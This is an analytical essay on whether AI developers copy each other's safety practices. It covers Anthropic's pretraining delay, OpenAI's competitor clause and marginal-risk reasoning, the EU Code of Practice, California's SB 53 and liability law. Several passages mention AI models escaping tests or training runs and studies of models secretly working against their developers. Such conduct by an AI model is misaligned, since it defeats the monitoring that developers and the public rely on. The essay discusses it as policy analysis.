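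So even two pauses within a fortnight are weak evidence that one developer followed another. The evidence would be much stronger if a company took a step without having had an accident of its own, and Anthropic's delay in November gave its rivals a chance to do that.

### The delay in November

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first large stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company mainly wanted time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, or how well its behaviour fits what people intend and value. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months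 apart.

Anthropic used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that dozens of technical employees had already moved from building models to safety and security work, and that more than 100 others were following. Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

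Anthropic had also postponed full internal use of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company wanted safety and security measures to keep up with the pace of development.

The most unusual step was to wait 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. Anthropic's aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build successively better AI systems. Research on safety and security can go ahead during the wait. Amodei wants the law to make every frontier developer wait much longer, perhaps 60 to 90 days.

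According to The Straits Times, METR reported earlier in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. If METR used the same measure as Anthropic did in its April policy, the company was close to its own threshold.

The delay also seems to conflict with Anthropic's argument in February that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others carried on. Nine months later, Anthropic held back alone. One possible explanation is that a six-week delay only weakens its competitive position, whereas an open-ended pause could eliminate it. Amodei still considers stopping AI development altogether infeasible and undesirable. Anthropic's written policy therefore doesn't commit a follower to pausing alone, but a follower that copies Anthropic's conduct will sometimes hold back anyway.

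*Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical post on the Tech Trenches blog, questions whether the November step was as large or as new as it looked. It points out that Anthropic had already disclosed the delay on 26 October, in the document it filed before selling shares to the public. Anthropic told investors there that it had recently put off pretraining a new model "for more than a month". Outsiders never saw the original schedule and can't check when training begins. Anthropic also released new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November. The post accepts that the schedule probably did change, since false statements in such a filing carry legal risk, but notes that Anthropic alone decides when the delay ends.

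If OpenAI or Google read the filing, they knew about the delay five weeks before the newspapers reported it. So a rival that slowed down in mid-November, before Amodei's essay, could still have been responding to Anthropic.

### How rivals responded

OpenAI's leaders published a statement the same day, "mere hours after" Amodei's essay, according to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. In the statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed two principles for the industry. Developers should limit how intelligent AI becomes relative to people and raise the limit over time. They should also have to show that their safeguards are good enough before passing each of a series of capability thresholds.

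They suggested basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, which measures how well a language model predicts text, with lower scores meaning better predictions. OpenAI regards perplexity as its closest approximation to a model's IQ. At the first threshold, the main question would be whether people can still monitor what the model is doing. OpenAI also decided to publish its own perplexity figures over time, despite their commercial value.

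OpenAI proposed a limit on how capable models become, while Amodei wanted a limit on how quickly they improve each other. Altman and Brockman didn't announce a new delay or waiting period. If OpenAI had been copying Anthropic, we would expect some version of the 14 days, or at least a comment on them. OpenAI is also unlikely to have worked out its proposal from scratch in a few hours.

Most likely, OpenAI and Anthropic shared the same worries, and Anthropic's essay affected at most the timing of OpenAI's statement. Both companies had spent the autumn dealing with accidents and warnings about self-improving AI. The argument was already under way by 25 November, when Axios reported that AI leaders were clashing over "surrendering human free will". OpenAI may have timed its statement to answer Anthropic, but the statement also came out on the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT's release, as Landymore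 notes.

The two companies do agree that acting alone is difficult. According to NDTV Profit, OpenAI complained that it has to make major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards, which resembles Anthropic's reasoning from February. OpenAI could have borrowed the argument, but any company in a close race would probably think of it on its own.

As of early December, Google, Meta and xAI don't appear to have announced a similar delay or waiting period. Google released Gemini 4 Neon before Amodei's essay, so the release can't have been a response to it. A few days is also very little time for a large company to change a training schedule. One rival made a statement, but none is known to have slowed down because of Anthropic.

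### The race to the top

Anthropic said in February that one of the original aims of its safety policy was to encourage a "race to the top" in which other developers would follow its lead. It counted as successes the frameworks at OpenAI and Google DeepMind and the filters that some companies built to block help with biological weapons.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gives the fullest version of the argument. Several companies can build powerful AI, so the risk depends heavily on how they build it. A careful company at the frontier can publish its safety techniques for others to use. It can show that responsible practices are possible, which attracts talented people and pushes other companies to match it. It can also share what it learns about the risks, so that the public can oversee the industry better. If all this works, the company lowers the risk from everyone's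 models, and the world is safer than it would be without the company.

Amodei describes how the pressure works in recruiting. Many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice X. Amodei asks candidates who accept a job to tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic because of X. Once a few have done so, "other companies become much more interested in X", almost without fail. He has sometimes seen the same effect with customers and the media.

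This account plausibly explains how a safety practice could spread without anyone agreeing to it. It may also explain why companies copied the outline of Anthropic's framework far more readily than its security measures. A job candidate can read a published framework and mention it in an email, but can't easily see how well a company protects its weights. If candidates reward what they can see, rivals will mostly copy the visible parts. But Amodei doesn't name a practice or a company, so outsiders can't check how often the method works or how much the rivals changed.

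Mowshowitz calls the recruiting effect "a cool dynamic" and thinks it usually does good. But he worries that a candidate who wants to fit in at Anthropic might turn down another company by citing a practice they don't care much about. That company would then overestimate how much the practice matters to the people it wants to hire. A follower could therefore copy a practice because of what people feel they ought to say in job interviews.

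Mowshowitz's main objection is that Anthropic competes both on safety and to build the most capable AI, and its rivals respond to both. Amodei partly concedes this, writing that the race to the top works better for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz thinks that even Anthropic's standards are "woefully inadequate". If he is right, pulling everyone up to those standards while making everyone faster is a bad trade. He also points to Amodei's remark that a company can still exert some of this pressure on rivals from second place.

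The disagreement is about how much Anthropic's presence speeds up the other developers, and whether the best current practice is anywhere near good enough. If OpenAI and Google would have moved almost as quickly without Anthropic, its presence does little harm and even a modest improvement in safety is worth having. Amodei believes that AI can be built safely and promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. Mowshowitz finds no explanation of why Amodei believes this or how he would find out he was wrong.

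Amodei replies that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for safety. Mowshowitz agrees that it sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, but says that at other times it doesn't. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers have broken with the company, some because they think it has pushed the industry closer to recursive self-improvement. In November, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

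### Whether loosening spreads more easily

There are good reasons to expect loosening to spread faster than tightening. A company that drops a promise saves money immediately, while one that copies a six-week delay loses that time. A leader's retreat also makes it easier for others to retreat, because critics can no longer point to the leader as proof that the stricter rule is workable. The recruiting effect would weaken too, because once Anthropic had stopped promising to pause alone, no candidate could tell OpenAI that they had chosen Anthropic for that promise.

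The few known cases don't show this pattern clearly. After Anthropic tightened its rules in 2023, more and more companies did the same by publishing safety frameworks, and OpenAI soon matched the pledge on embedded evaluators in September 2026. Both were small commitments compared with delaying a model. The best-known case of a follower loosening its rules came before Anthropic loosened its own, so followers evidently didn't need Anthropic to go first.

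Whether a step spreads may therefore depend more on how much it demands of a developer than on whether it tightens or loosens safety practices. Undemanding steps spread in both directions, and demanding ones spread slowly or not at all. But this pattern rests on about half a dozen cases, several of which have other explanations, and rivals had only a few days to respond to the November delay before the evidence ends. That is too little evidence to conclude that loosening spreads more easily.

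Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent on the morning of the announcement, which weakly suggests that restraint may cost companies less than they fear. Tech Trenches warns against reading much into the rise, because an index provider was adding the shares to its indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy. Still, a rival's board that expected investors to punish a delay would have seen no sign of that reaction.

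The 14-day wait may show more clearly whether other developers copy Anthropic, because Anthropic could as easily have chosen ten days or twenty. If OpenAI or Google adopts a wait of exactly 14 days in 2027, with the same exception for safety research and no accident to explain it, it will be hard to believe the company chose it independently.

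## Clauses that tie one developer's safeguards to a rival's

A competitor clause is a passage in a safety framework that lets a developer change its safeguards because of what a rival has done. A follower normally copies a company that it thinks knows more about safety, but a competitor clause can tie a developer's safeguards to those of a company it considers careless. If a rival builds something dangerous, the developer can end up with weaker safeguards without changing a word of its framework.

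### What OpenAI's clause allows

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last updated on 15 April 2025, covers three areas: biology and chemistry, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. In each area, OpenAI set a High threshold for models that make existing dangers significantly worse and a Critical threshold for models that could create a new kind of danger.

The clause applies when a rival develops or releases a model that reaches either threshold without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm this, then assess that weakening its own safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. If it goes ahead, it must publicly acknowledge the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information that supports that comparison. It may change its safeguards only in the area concerned, so a rival's poorly safeguarded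 biology model wouldn't allow OpenAI to weaken its safeguards against cyberattacks.

In its short public summary, OpenAI mentioned only a rival that "releases a high-risk system". Fortune (2025) reported criticism of that sentence when the framework came out. The full clause also covers a model that a rival has built but not released. OpenAI would find that much harder to confirm, because only insiders can test an unreleased model.

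The clause may also apply to OpenAI's strongest promise, which is to halt further development at any of the three Critical thresholds until it has specified good enough safeguards. Because the halt is one of the safeguard guidelines, OpenAI could argue that it may continue if a rival has already carelessly built such a model. This became a practical question in September 2026, when OpenAI decided that its Astra model had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks.

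OpenAI checks all these conditions itself. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leaders decide, and a committee of the board oversees them. The clause doesn't require an outsider to confirm what the rival did. It also sets no notice period and doesn't require OpenAI to restore its safeguards if the rival improves.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on a discussion forum, argues that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI generally didn't specify how sure it must be that its safeguards work. Without a stated level of assurance, outsiders would struggle to tell whether OpenAI had lowered its safeguards, or whether they were still better than the rival's.

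A rival's conduct can also influence OpenAI without the clause. Before a release, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards are sufficient, partly by considering the "baseline risk from other deployments". It reviews other companies' models that have crossed the thresholds and any public evidence of their safeguards. OpenAI did not attach the clause's conditions to this review. It promises to publish its reasoning for major releases but may redact or summarise it, so a rival's weak safeguards could change a decision without OpenAI announcing that it had adjusted its own.

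### Whether the clause is still in force

OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Most of the text dated from 2023. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) attributes the decision to the break-in at Hugging Face and to OpenAI's finding that Astra might be at the Critical threshold.

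*Path to Astra* explains that two weeks later OpenAI still used the existing framework to class Astra as Critical. On 28 September, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". The practices are safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a training run is safe enough to continue. OpenAI had introduced safety cases into its work by 18 November. As of early December it doesn't appear to have published a new Preparedness Framework, so the April 2025 clause is probably still in force.

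OpenAI also wrote a *Frontier Governance Framework* in 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. Under the framework's rules for accepting risk, OpenAI doesn't release a model if the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, and the rules make no exception for cases where a rival is careless. OpenAI would still have to comply with the framework if it used its competitor clause, but it would largely decide for itself what level of risk was acceptable.

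### Similar passages at other developers

Google, Anthropic and Meta also take account of other companies, though in different ways.

| Developer | Trigger | Permitted change | Required disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (April 2025) | A rival builds or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | Weaker safeguards in the same area, but still stronger than the rival's | A public acknowledgement, and information showing that OpenAI is still more protective |
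| Anthropic (July 2026) | Anthropic is confident that other relevant developers are following its industry-wide recommendations | Anthropic aims to follow them too | Regular Risk Reports on its overall risk; no separate notice known |
| Google (2026) | Other developers protect the weights of similar models no better than Google does | Google may count its own protection as adequate, on this ground among others | None known |
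| Meta (2025) | Other tools already make the same catastrophe possible | A new model may fall short of the highest threshold | None known |

Meta's passage isn't strictly a competitor clause. Meta reserved its highest threshold for models that would uniquely enable a catastrophe. If a rival's model already enabled that catastrophe, Meta could argue that its own model no longer did so uniquely, without invoking an exception.

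OpenAI may do less if a rival does less, whereas Anthropic aims to do more if its rivals do more, because it thinks a careful developer acting alone may not make the world safer. Rivals' good conduct could also let Anthropic relax one precaution. It recommends that developers protect their weights against the strongest plausible thieves, but they wouldn't need to guard against theft by each other if they were all under a credible safety regime.

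A follower should therefore check what a clause permits before copying it. If every developer adopted OpenAI's version, each could cite a rival's carelessness as grounds for going below its own basic plan. Anthropic's version would not allow that, but it would let them all wait for somebody else to go first.

There is no public sign that OpenAI has used its clause. It would have had to announce the change, and in 2026 it mostly became more cautious. For example, it held back GPT-6.1 Astra until it could meet its safety standards. Anthropic wrote in July that the situation behind its collective-action argument had still not arisen. The effects of Google's and Meta's passages are harder to track because they bear on ordinary judgements about whether a model is safe enough, so outsiders might never learn that a rival's behaviour had changed a decision.

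### Why a developer may count only the risk it adds

These passages rely on the idea of marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what is already available from other models and sources:

marginal risk = risk with the model − risk without it

Suppose a hundred criminals want an AI model's help with a cyberattack. Cedar offers a capable model with no filter, and Alder offers an equally capable one with a perfect filter. All hundred use Cedar's. If Alder now removes its filter, fifty may switch to Alder, but the same hundred criminals still get the same help. The marginal risk of removing the filter is therefore zero. Keeping it has a downside, because it will sometimes block a security engineer who asks similar questions for good reasons.

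Every developer has to reason like this to some extent. A developer that counted all the risk connected with a subject couldn't release a model that explains textbook chemistry. OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is "net new", meaning people couldn't cause the same harm using existing tools without frontier AI. OpenAI acknowledges that Meta's framework partly informed its criteria for choosing which dangers to track, so followers can copy ways of counting risk as well as safeguards.

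The result depends on what "without the model" means. OpenAI's High threshold in biology measures a model's help against the tools available in 2021. For Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons, the baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Neither baseline includes Cedar's model, so its release can't lower the risk that the developers attribute to their own models. However, Cedar's model does count under OpenAI's competitor clause.

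OpenAI uses a fixed baseline to decide whether a model is dangerous and a moving one to decide how strong its safeguards must be. After a rival's careless release, a model rated High would keep that rating, but OpenAI could require weaker safeguards for it, and the rating alone wouldn't show the change.

### How small steps add up

An invented example shows what can happen when the baseline moves. Suppose that the risk from all AI models is 100 units, and that all developers follow the same rule: a new release may add up to 10 percent to the risk already present. The first release brings the total to 110. The next developer takes 110 as its baseline and may add 11, which makes 121. After ten releases the total is

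100 × 1.1^10 ≈ 259

The risk is now about 2.6 times what it was at the start, although every developer followed the rule. It first exceeded double the original level at the eighth release.

Now suppose the developers fix the baseline at the original 100. They could read the rule in two ways. If each release may add 10 percent of the original risk, ten releases can double the total to 200. If all releases together may add only 10 percent, the total stops at 110, and nobody can add more until someone reduces the risk elsewhere.

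| Rule | After 1 release | After 5 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each release may add 10% of the current risk | 110 | 161 | 259 |
| Each release may add 10% of the original risk | 110 | 150 | 200 |
| All releases together may add 10% of the original risk | 110 | 110 | 110 |

A fixed baseline slows the growth, but only a shared limit stops it. A developer can apply the first two rules on its own. A shared limit requires someone to add up what all the companies have done and decide who may use what is left of the limit.

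No real framework has a 10 percent rule. OpenAI's clause requires that a change not "meaningfully" increase the overall risk, and a company could decide each time that its own small increase isn't meaningful.

OpenAI's duty to stay more protective than the rival limits the damage. Suppose Alder's filter blocks 99 percent of dangerous requests, Birch's blocks 95 percent and Cedar's blocks 80 percent. If Alder and Birch both have OpenAI's clause and meet its other conditions, each could go down to 81 percent, but neither could go below Cedar's level. A newcomer that blocked only 60 percent would lower that limit for both. Because the duty concerns the strength of the safeguards, the total risk can still rise with the same filters if the models get better or more people use them.

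Copying makes this worse. Suppose five companies adopt the same clause, and each treats an increase of less than 5 percent as not meaningful. One careless release then leads all five to consider weakening their safeguards. Each correctly calculates that weakening its own would add 4 percent and goes ahead, so together they add about 20 percent.

### Whether a rival can make a safeguard useless

The best argument for competitor clauses is that a safeguard may cost a lot and protect nobody once a rival has released the same ability without protection. If Cedar publishes its model's weights, criminals can keep running the model on their own computers, and Cedar can't take it back. Alder's filter would then mostly annoy honest customers, some of whom would leave for Cedar. Publishing the conditions under which a company would weaken its safeguards also seems better than promising never to weaken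 them and then quietly rewriting the promise.

I find this convincing for a narrow set of cases, namely filters against misuse when an equally capable model is freely and permanently available.

If Cedar offers its model only through its own website, it could add a filter next week, and Alder's reason for dropping its own would disappear. Also, not all criminals switch to Cedar. If ten of the hundred would have tried only Alder's model, because they already had an account or hadn't heard of Cedar, Alder's filter still stops those ten.

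The argument doesn't work for safeguards against a model that misbehaves on its own. OpenAI's framework covers both malicious users and misaligned models, but its competitor clause doesn't distinguish between them. A criminal who gets help from Cedar no longer needs Alder, but if Cedar's AI agents escape from a test, Alder's agents are no less likely to escape too, and a second escape would add to the harm.

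These clauses matter because safeguards can be expensive. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI introduced monitoring that checks every token (a small piece of text) that a model processes during training runs for its most capable models. The monitoring is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying activity. Constantin reports that it requires roughly 20 percent more computing power, and that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do. A rival that skips the monitoring saves money, which gives OpenAI a commercial reason to skip it too, even though the rival's decision doesn't make OpenAI's own models any safer to leave unmonitored.

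These clauses also create a conflict of interest, because the company that decides whether a safeguard has become useless would save money by weakening it. The company also has to judge a rival's model with limited information. When xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, for example, other developers had little official evidence of how well xAI had protected it. With so little evidence, a company in a hurry could easily assume that a rival's safeguards were missing.

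### Possible remedies

Developers could keep competitor clauses but make them harder to misuse. A fixed baseline would stop each careless release from becoming the new point of comparison, and OpenAI and Anthropic already use one in some of their thresholds. But a fixed baseline gets out of date, so a developer that compares everything with 2021 may spend money guarding an ability that has been freely available for years.

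Under its present clause, OpenAI could announce weaker safeguards on the day it introduces them. A thirty-day notice period would give outside experts time to check its reasoning, and give the rival time to fix its model and remove the reason for the change. The clause could also expire after a few months unless OpenAI showed that the rival's model was still available and still poorly protected.

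Outside confirmation would address the conflict of interest. Anthropic thinks third parties should ultimately decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether the arguments are good enough. Until then, it suggests that auditors or standards bodies review these arguments under voluntary arrangements. A reviewer who saw several companies' plans could also notice when five of them were planning the same small change.

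Common standards would remove much of the need for competitor clauses. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports OpenAI's argument that shared standards would let companies keep building more capable models without putting the more cautious companies at a disadvantage. But the companies would need a common measure of capability. OpenAI proposed perplexity, though its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and miss some improvements, such as those from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify the figures OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code. OpenAI also left open who would enforce the standards and what part governments would play.

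## Laws that let developers rely on others' practice

The European Union and California both have rules for safety frameworks that refer to what other developers do. Under the EU's rules, a developer can skip some outside checks if its model is no more dangerous than one already assessed. California requires large developers to explain how they use industry best practices.

The EU's rule is in the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Signing the code is voluntary. Developers who sign can use it to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, but following it isn't conclusive evidence of compliance. The chapter applies only to the most advanced models. The experts who led the drafting expected it to cover about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's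 *Safety & Security Chapter*.

### What counts as a similarly safe model

Under the code, a model counts as "similarly safe or safer" if it compares well with a safe reference model. Developers make the comparison separately for each danger, so a model can meet the standard on biological weapons but not on cyberattacks.

A reference model has to meet three conditions:

1. It has been through the code's full risk assessment with an acceptable result, and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, has received a report on it. A model that was on the market before the code came out in July 2025 also meets this condition.
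2. The developer relying on it knows enough about its design, abilities, behaviour and safeguards.
3. There is no other good reason to think that its risks are unacceptable.

Under the first condition's exception for older models, a model released in June 2025 can serve as a reference even though nobody assessed it under the code. If its developer missed a danger, the mistake can pass to every model that later companies compare with it.

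The new model must then meet three conditions when compared with the reference model. Its developer must foresee no materially different way for it to cause harm. The model must score no higher than the reference model on quick, up-to-date tests, apart from differences too small to matter. The developer must also know of no difference in abilities, behaviour or safeguards that would materially raise the risk. If the developer lacks information about the reference model, it must leave a wide safety margin.

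| Duty | Most models under the chapter | Similarly safe models |
|---|---|---|
| Tests by outside experts before release | Required, unless the developer searches and finds nobody qualified | Not required |
| Free access for outside experts after release | Required, including to a version with the fewest safeguards | Not required |
| Updated report to the AI Office | At least every six months for the developer's most capable models | No six-monthly update if the model qualifies for every danger identified |
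| Public summary of the report | Required where it helps to assess or reduce risk | Not required |

The developer must still look for dangers, test the model itself and put safeguards in place. It also has to explain to the AI Office why both models meet the conditions.

### One follower that qualifies and one that doesn't

Suppose Alder has assessed a model, sent its report to the AI Office and published the weights. It also gives Birch its full test results and details of its training and safeguards. Birch's new model has a similar design and the same safeguards, and scores 58 on a biology test where Alder's scores 62. With this information, Birch could fully assess Alder's model itself, so under the code it counts as knowing enough about that model. Birch can skip the outside tests for biological weapons.

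Cedar's model also scores 58, but Cedar wants to compare it with a different Alder model, which Alder offers only through its website. Cedar can run the biology test on that model, and it scores 62 too. But Cedar can't see the weights or tell how much Alder relies on a separate filter, monitoring or customer identity checks. If Alder turns away people whom Cedar would let in, the two models could carry very different risks despite their similar scores.

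The code doesn't strictly rule out a comparison without the weights. Cedar could argue that it knows enough, but it would have to do so for safeguards it has never seen. The comparison fails because Cedar lacks information, even if its model is safe.

Few leaders will tell a rival as much as Alder told Birch, so the rule probably mostly helps companies that release several models of their own. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of Anthropic, which could show that its large model, Opus, is safe and give similar safeguards to the smaller Sonnet. A follower can copy the wording of such a claim from the section on similarly safe models in METR's example framework (2025), but would still need the information to support the claim.

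Under the code, a follower can rely on a leader's assessment only if the follower knows nearly enough to repeat the assessment itself. This is much stricter than the Frontier Model Forum's shortcut of comparing biology scores alone.

The code also deals with reference models that turn out to be unsafe. If Alder's model loses its status as a reference, Birch has six months to find another reference or do the work it skipped. A serious accident involving Alder's model may also require Birch to update its own report. Birch therefore has to correct errors it inherits from Alder, but it could sell its model for up to six months before any outside expert tests it.

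### When a rival's release removes a duty

The code has another exemption that depends on what other developers do. A developer doesn't have to follow the security commitment for a model that is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. This makes sense because a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model. But whenever somebody publishes the weights of a stronger model, the exemption covers more models, whether or not the published model was safe to release. The exemption resembles a competitor clause, except that it applies automatically and the developer doesn't have to announce anything.

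The AI Office has been stricter about marginal risk. According to Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* (2026), the office told the code's signatories at a July meeting that clauses based on marginal risk may apply only in exceptional circumstances, with strict requirements for evidence and procedure.

The AI Office could not enforce the AI Act's rules for these models until 2 August 2026. In late August it sent its first formal requests for information, some of which concerned outside evaluations and monitoring after release, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026). A similarly safe model needs no outside evaluations. Its developer must still monitor it after release, but doesn't have to give outside experts free access for this. By late November the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and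 Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Requests and questions are early steps in an investigation, and the office isn't publicly known to have accepted or rejected any claim that a model is similarly safe.

### What California asks about best practice

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and have over $500 million in yearly revenue (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). The law requires these companies to have a safety framework that describes how they approach "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices", according to the bill's summary on CalMatters.

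A company can describe its approach to best practices without adopting any of them. If Birch wrote that it had studied the leading companies' tests and chosen two of the five, it would arguably have done what this passage requires. SB 53 therefore requires developers to address the leaders' practices, but the enforceable standard is mostly each developer's own framework. The state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty from a company that breaks the law (Morrison Foerster, 2025).

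Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) criticises this design. The advocacy group prefers the approach of New York's RAISE Act. The version lawmakers had passed required reasonable safeguards and barred developers from releasing models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks. The group also wants federal agencies to be able to turn the industry's best practices into minimum standards.

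The industry's consensus may also be hard to identify, since Anterola and colleagues found that companies' thresholds differ considerably. Companies agree more on having thresholds and testing models before release, so the phrase probably gives more guidance on a framework's outline than on its numbers.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than a billion dollars in damage. OpenAI's definition of severe harm, like Anthropic's in 2023, starts much higher, at thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars. A developer that copied those figures would have to lower them considerably to include every risk covered by the law.

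### Whether the legal norm falls when leaders loosen

Suppose three developers, Alder, Birch and Cedar, all promise outside testers thirty days, and Alder and Birch then cut the period to ten. SB 53 still holds Cedar to its promise of thirty. But Cedar can revise its framework and truthfully write that most of the industry now gives ten days. The norm then falls, but only after a delay, and there is a public record of who lowered it.

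In the EU, how far a developer can rely on others' practice depends on which term in the code applies. The code defines "best practice" as what developers accept as the best methods "at any given point in time", so this standard changes with their practice and could fall if enough of them stopped accepting a demanding method. In many places, however, the code requires the "state of the art", which it defines as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond best practice, and a method can remain at the forefront even if Alder finds it too expensive.

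The code also sets some fixed benchmarks, such as at least 20 business days as an appropriate time for most evaluations. Ten days would therefore be hard to defend even if every developer had switched to it. For this reason, I think the EU's norm is less likely than California's to weaken if leading developers weaken their practices, but much depends on how firmly the AI Office interprets "state of the art".

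### Anthropic's second framework

In December 2025 Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework to address SB 53 and other legal requirements. Anthropic was the first major AI company to set out its plans for complying with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). It kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary policy, which it said would reflect what it considers best practice, even where that goes beyond the law or differs from it.

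Two months later Anthropic loosened the voluntary policy. Version 3.0 withdrew the promise to pause and, as Anterola and colleagues point out, dropped cyberattacks as a category. The compliance framework does cover cyberattacks, and it describes how Anthropic sorts models into tiers for each danger and what protections it uses. Unless Anthropic has since removed the part on cyberattacks, the law requires it to keep following that published approach, even though the voluntary policy no longer lists them.

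Anthropic anticipated this effect in December, when it wrote that SB 53 ensures developers can't abandon such commitments "quietly" when models become more capable or competition intensifies. The law still lets developers abandon them openly, but it slows the process. A company that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

The law also protects only what a company chose to put in the legal document. Mowshowitz complains in thezvi that Anthropic showed it would write one framework for the law and another "for real". A company that fears penalties has a reason to keep its most ambitious promises in the voluntary document, where it can drop them more easily.

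A follower that wants to copy Anthropic should therefore know which document a practice comes from. The compliance framework contains the practices Anthropic was willing to be legally bound by. A follower with less than $500 million in revenue can copy the whole framework and still drop any part of it at any time, because SB 53 doesn't require a developer of that size to have one.

### Who answers when a copied practice fails

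Neither SB 53 nor the EU's code settles who pays for damage. Suppose Birch copies Alder's filter, a criminal gets past it, and Birch's model helps him shut down a hospital's computers. In the United States, the hospital could sue Birch for negligence, which means failing to take reasonable care. Birch would reply that it did what the leading company does.

American courts rejected a similar defence in *The T.J. Hooper*. In March 1928, the T.J. Hooper and another tugboat were towing coal barges up the east coast when a storm sank two of the barges off New Jersey. Neither tug had a working radio, so their captains missed weather warnings that would have sent them to shelter. Tug companies didn't generally supply radios at the time, but a federal appeals court in New York held the tugs' owner responsible in 1932. Judge Learned Hand accepted that common practice is usually reasonable, but wrote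 that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. He added that a suitable radio was cheap and that the courts would decide what care required.

Custom still counts as evidence under this rule. Birch could show that most developers use filters like Alder's, and a court might well find that enough. Birch's defence would be weaker if a cheap, well-known monitoring tool would have caught the criminal, and weaker still if Alder had publicly repaired the filter in March and Birch was still using the February version.

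Birch would also struggle to make Alder pay. Alder didn't supply the model, and it made Birch no promise by publishing a safety policy. If Alder had sold Birch the filter, their contract might divide the cost, but a follower that copies from a public document normally has no contract with the leader, so it bears the cost of the leader's mistake itself.

A new law could change this by protecting developers that comply with it. Amodei opposed such protection in November 2026, writing in a passage that thezvi quotes with approval that "simply complying with AI legislation should not protect AI companies from liability". He wants AI companies to be liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, with responsibility divided according to fault. Anthropic similarly proposes that federal law shouldn't displace claims under state law.

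The argument for shielding developers from liability when they comply with the law is that they would know what to do and have a strong reason to do it. Without that protection, a developer can follow every rule and still lose in court years later, when its decisions are judged in hindsight. The protection would be reasonable if the law set demanding minimum standards and someone checked that developers met them. It would be a bad idea under a law like SB 53, because a company could write a weak framework, follow it perfectly and owe nothing to the people it harmed.

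American courts have relied on *The T.J. Hooper* for decades, but none is publicly known to have applied it to an AI developer that copied a rival's safeguards. Negligence law itself may need to change for AI. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan argues that courts should let people recover for some economic and emotional injuries when a model behaves much like a person committing a serious wrong. He also proposes a malfunction doctrine like the one in product liability, which sometimes lets a victim rely on how a product failed without identifying the exact defect. If courts adopted it, a follower would gain even less from showing that its tests and filters matched the leader's.

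## Embedded evaluators: the same pledge on different terms

A developer that wants to show it took care needs outsiders to check its work, but until autumn 2026 they saw little of it. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's account before it was published.

Outside evaluators often got only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists what such tests miss. A model can do harm while only the developer's own staff are using it. Much also depends on the developer's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every copy of the model, which nobody can learn from the model alone. Apollo, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, had an interest in this argument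 because it wanted to become an embedded evaluator itself. But the break-in at Hugging Face is a good example of what these tests miss, because the trouble began long before there was a finished model to test.

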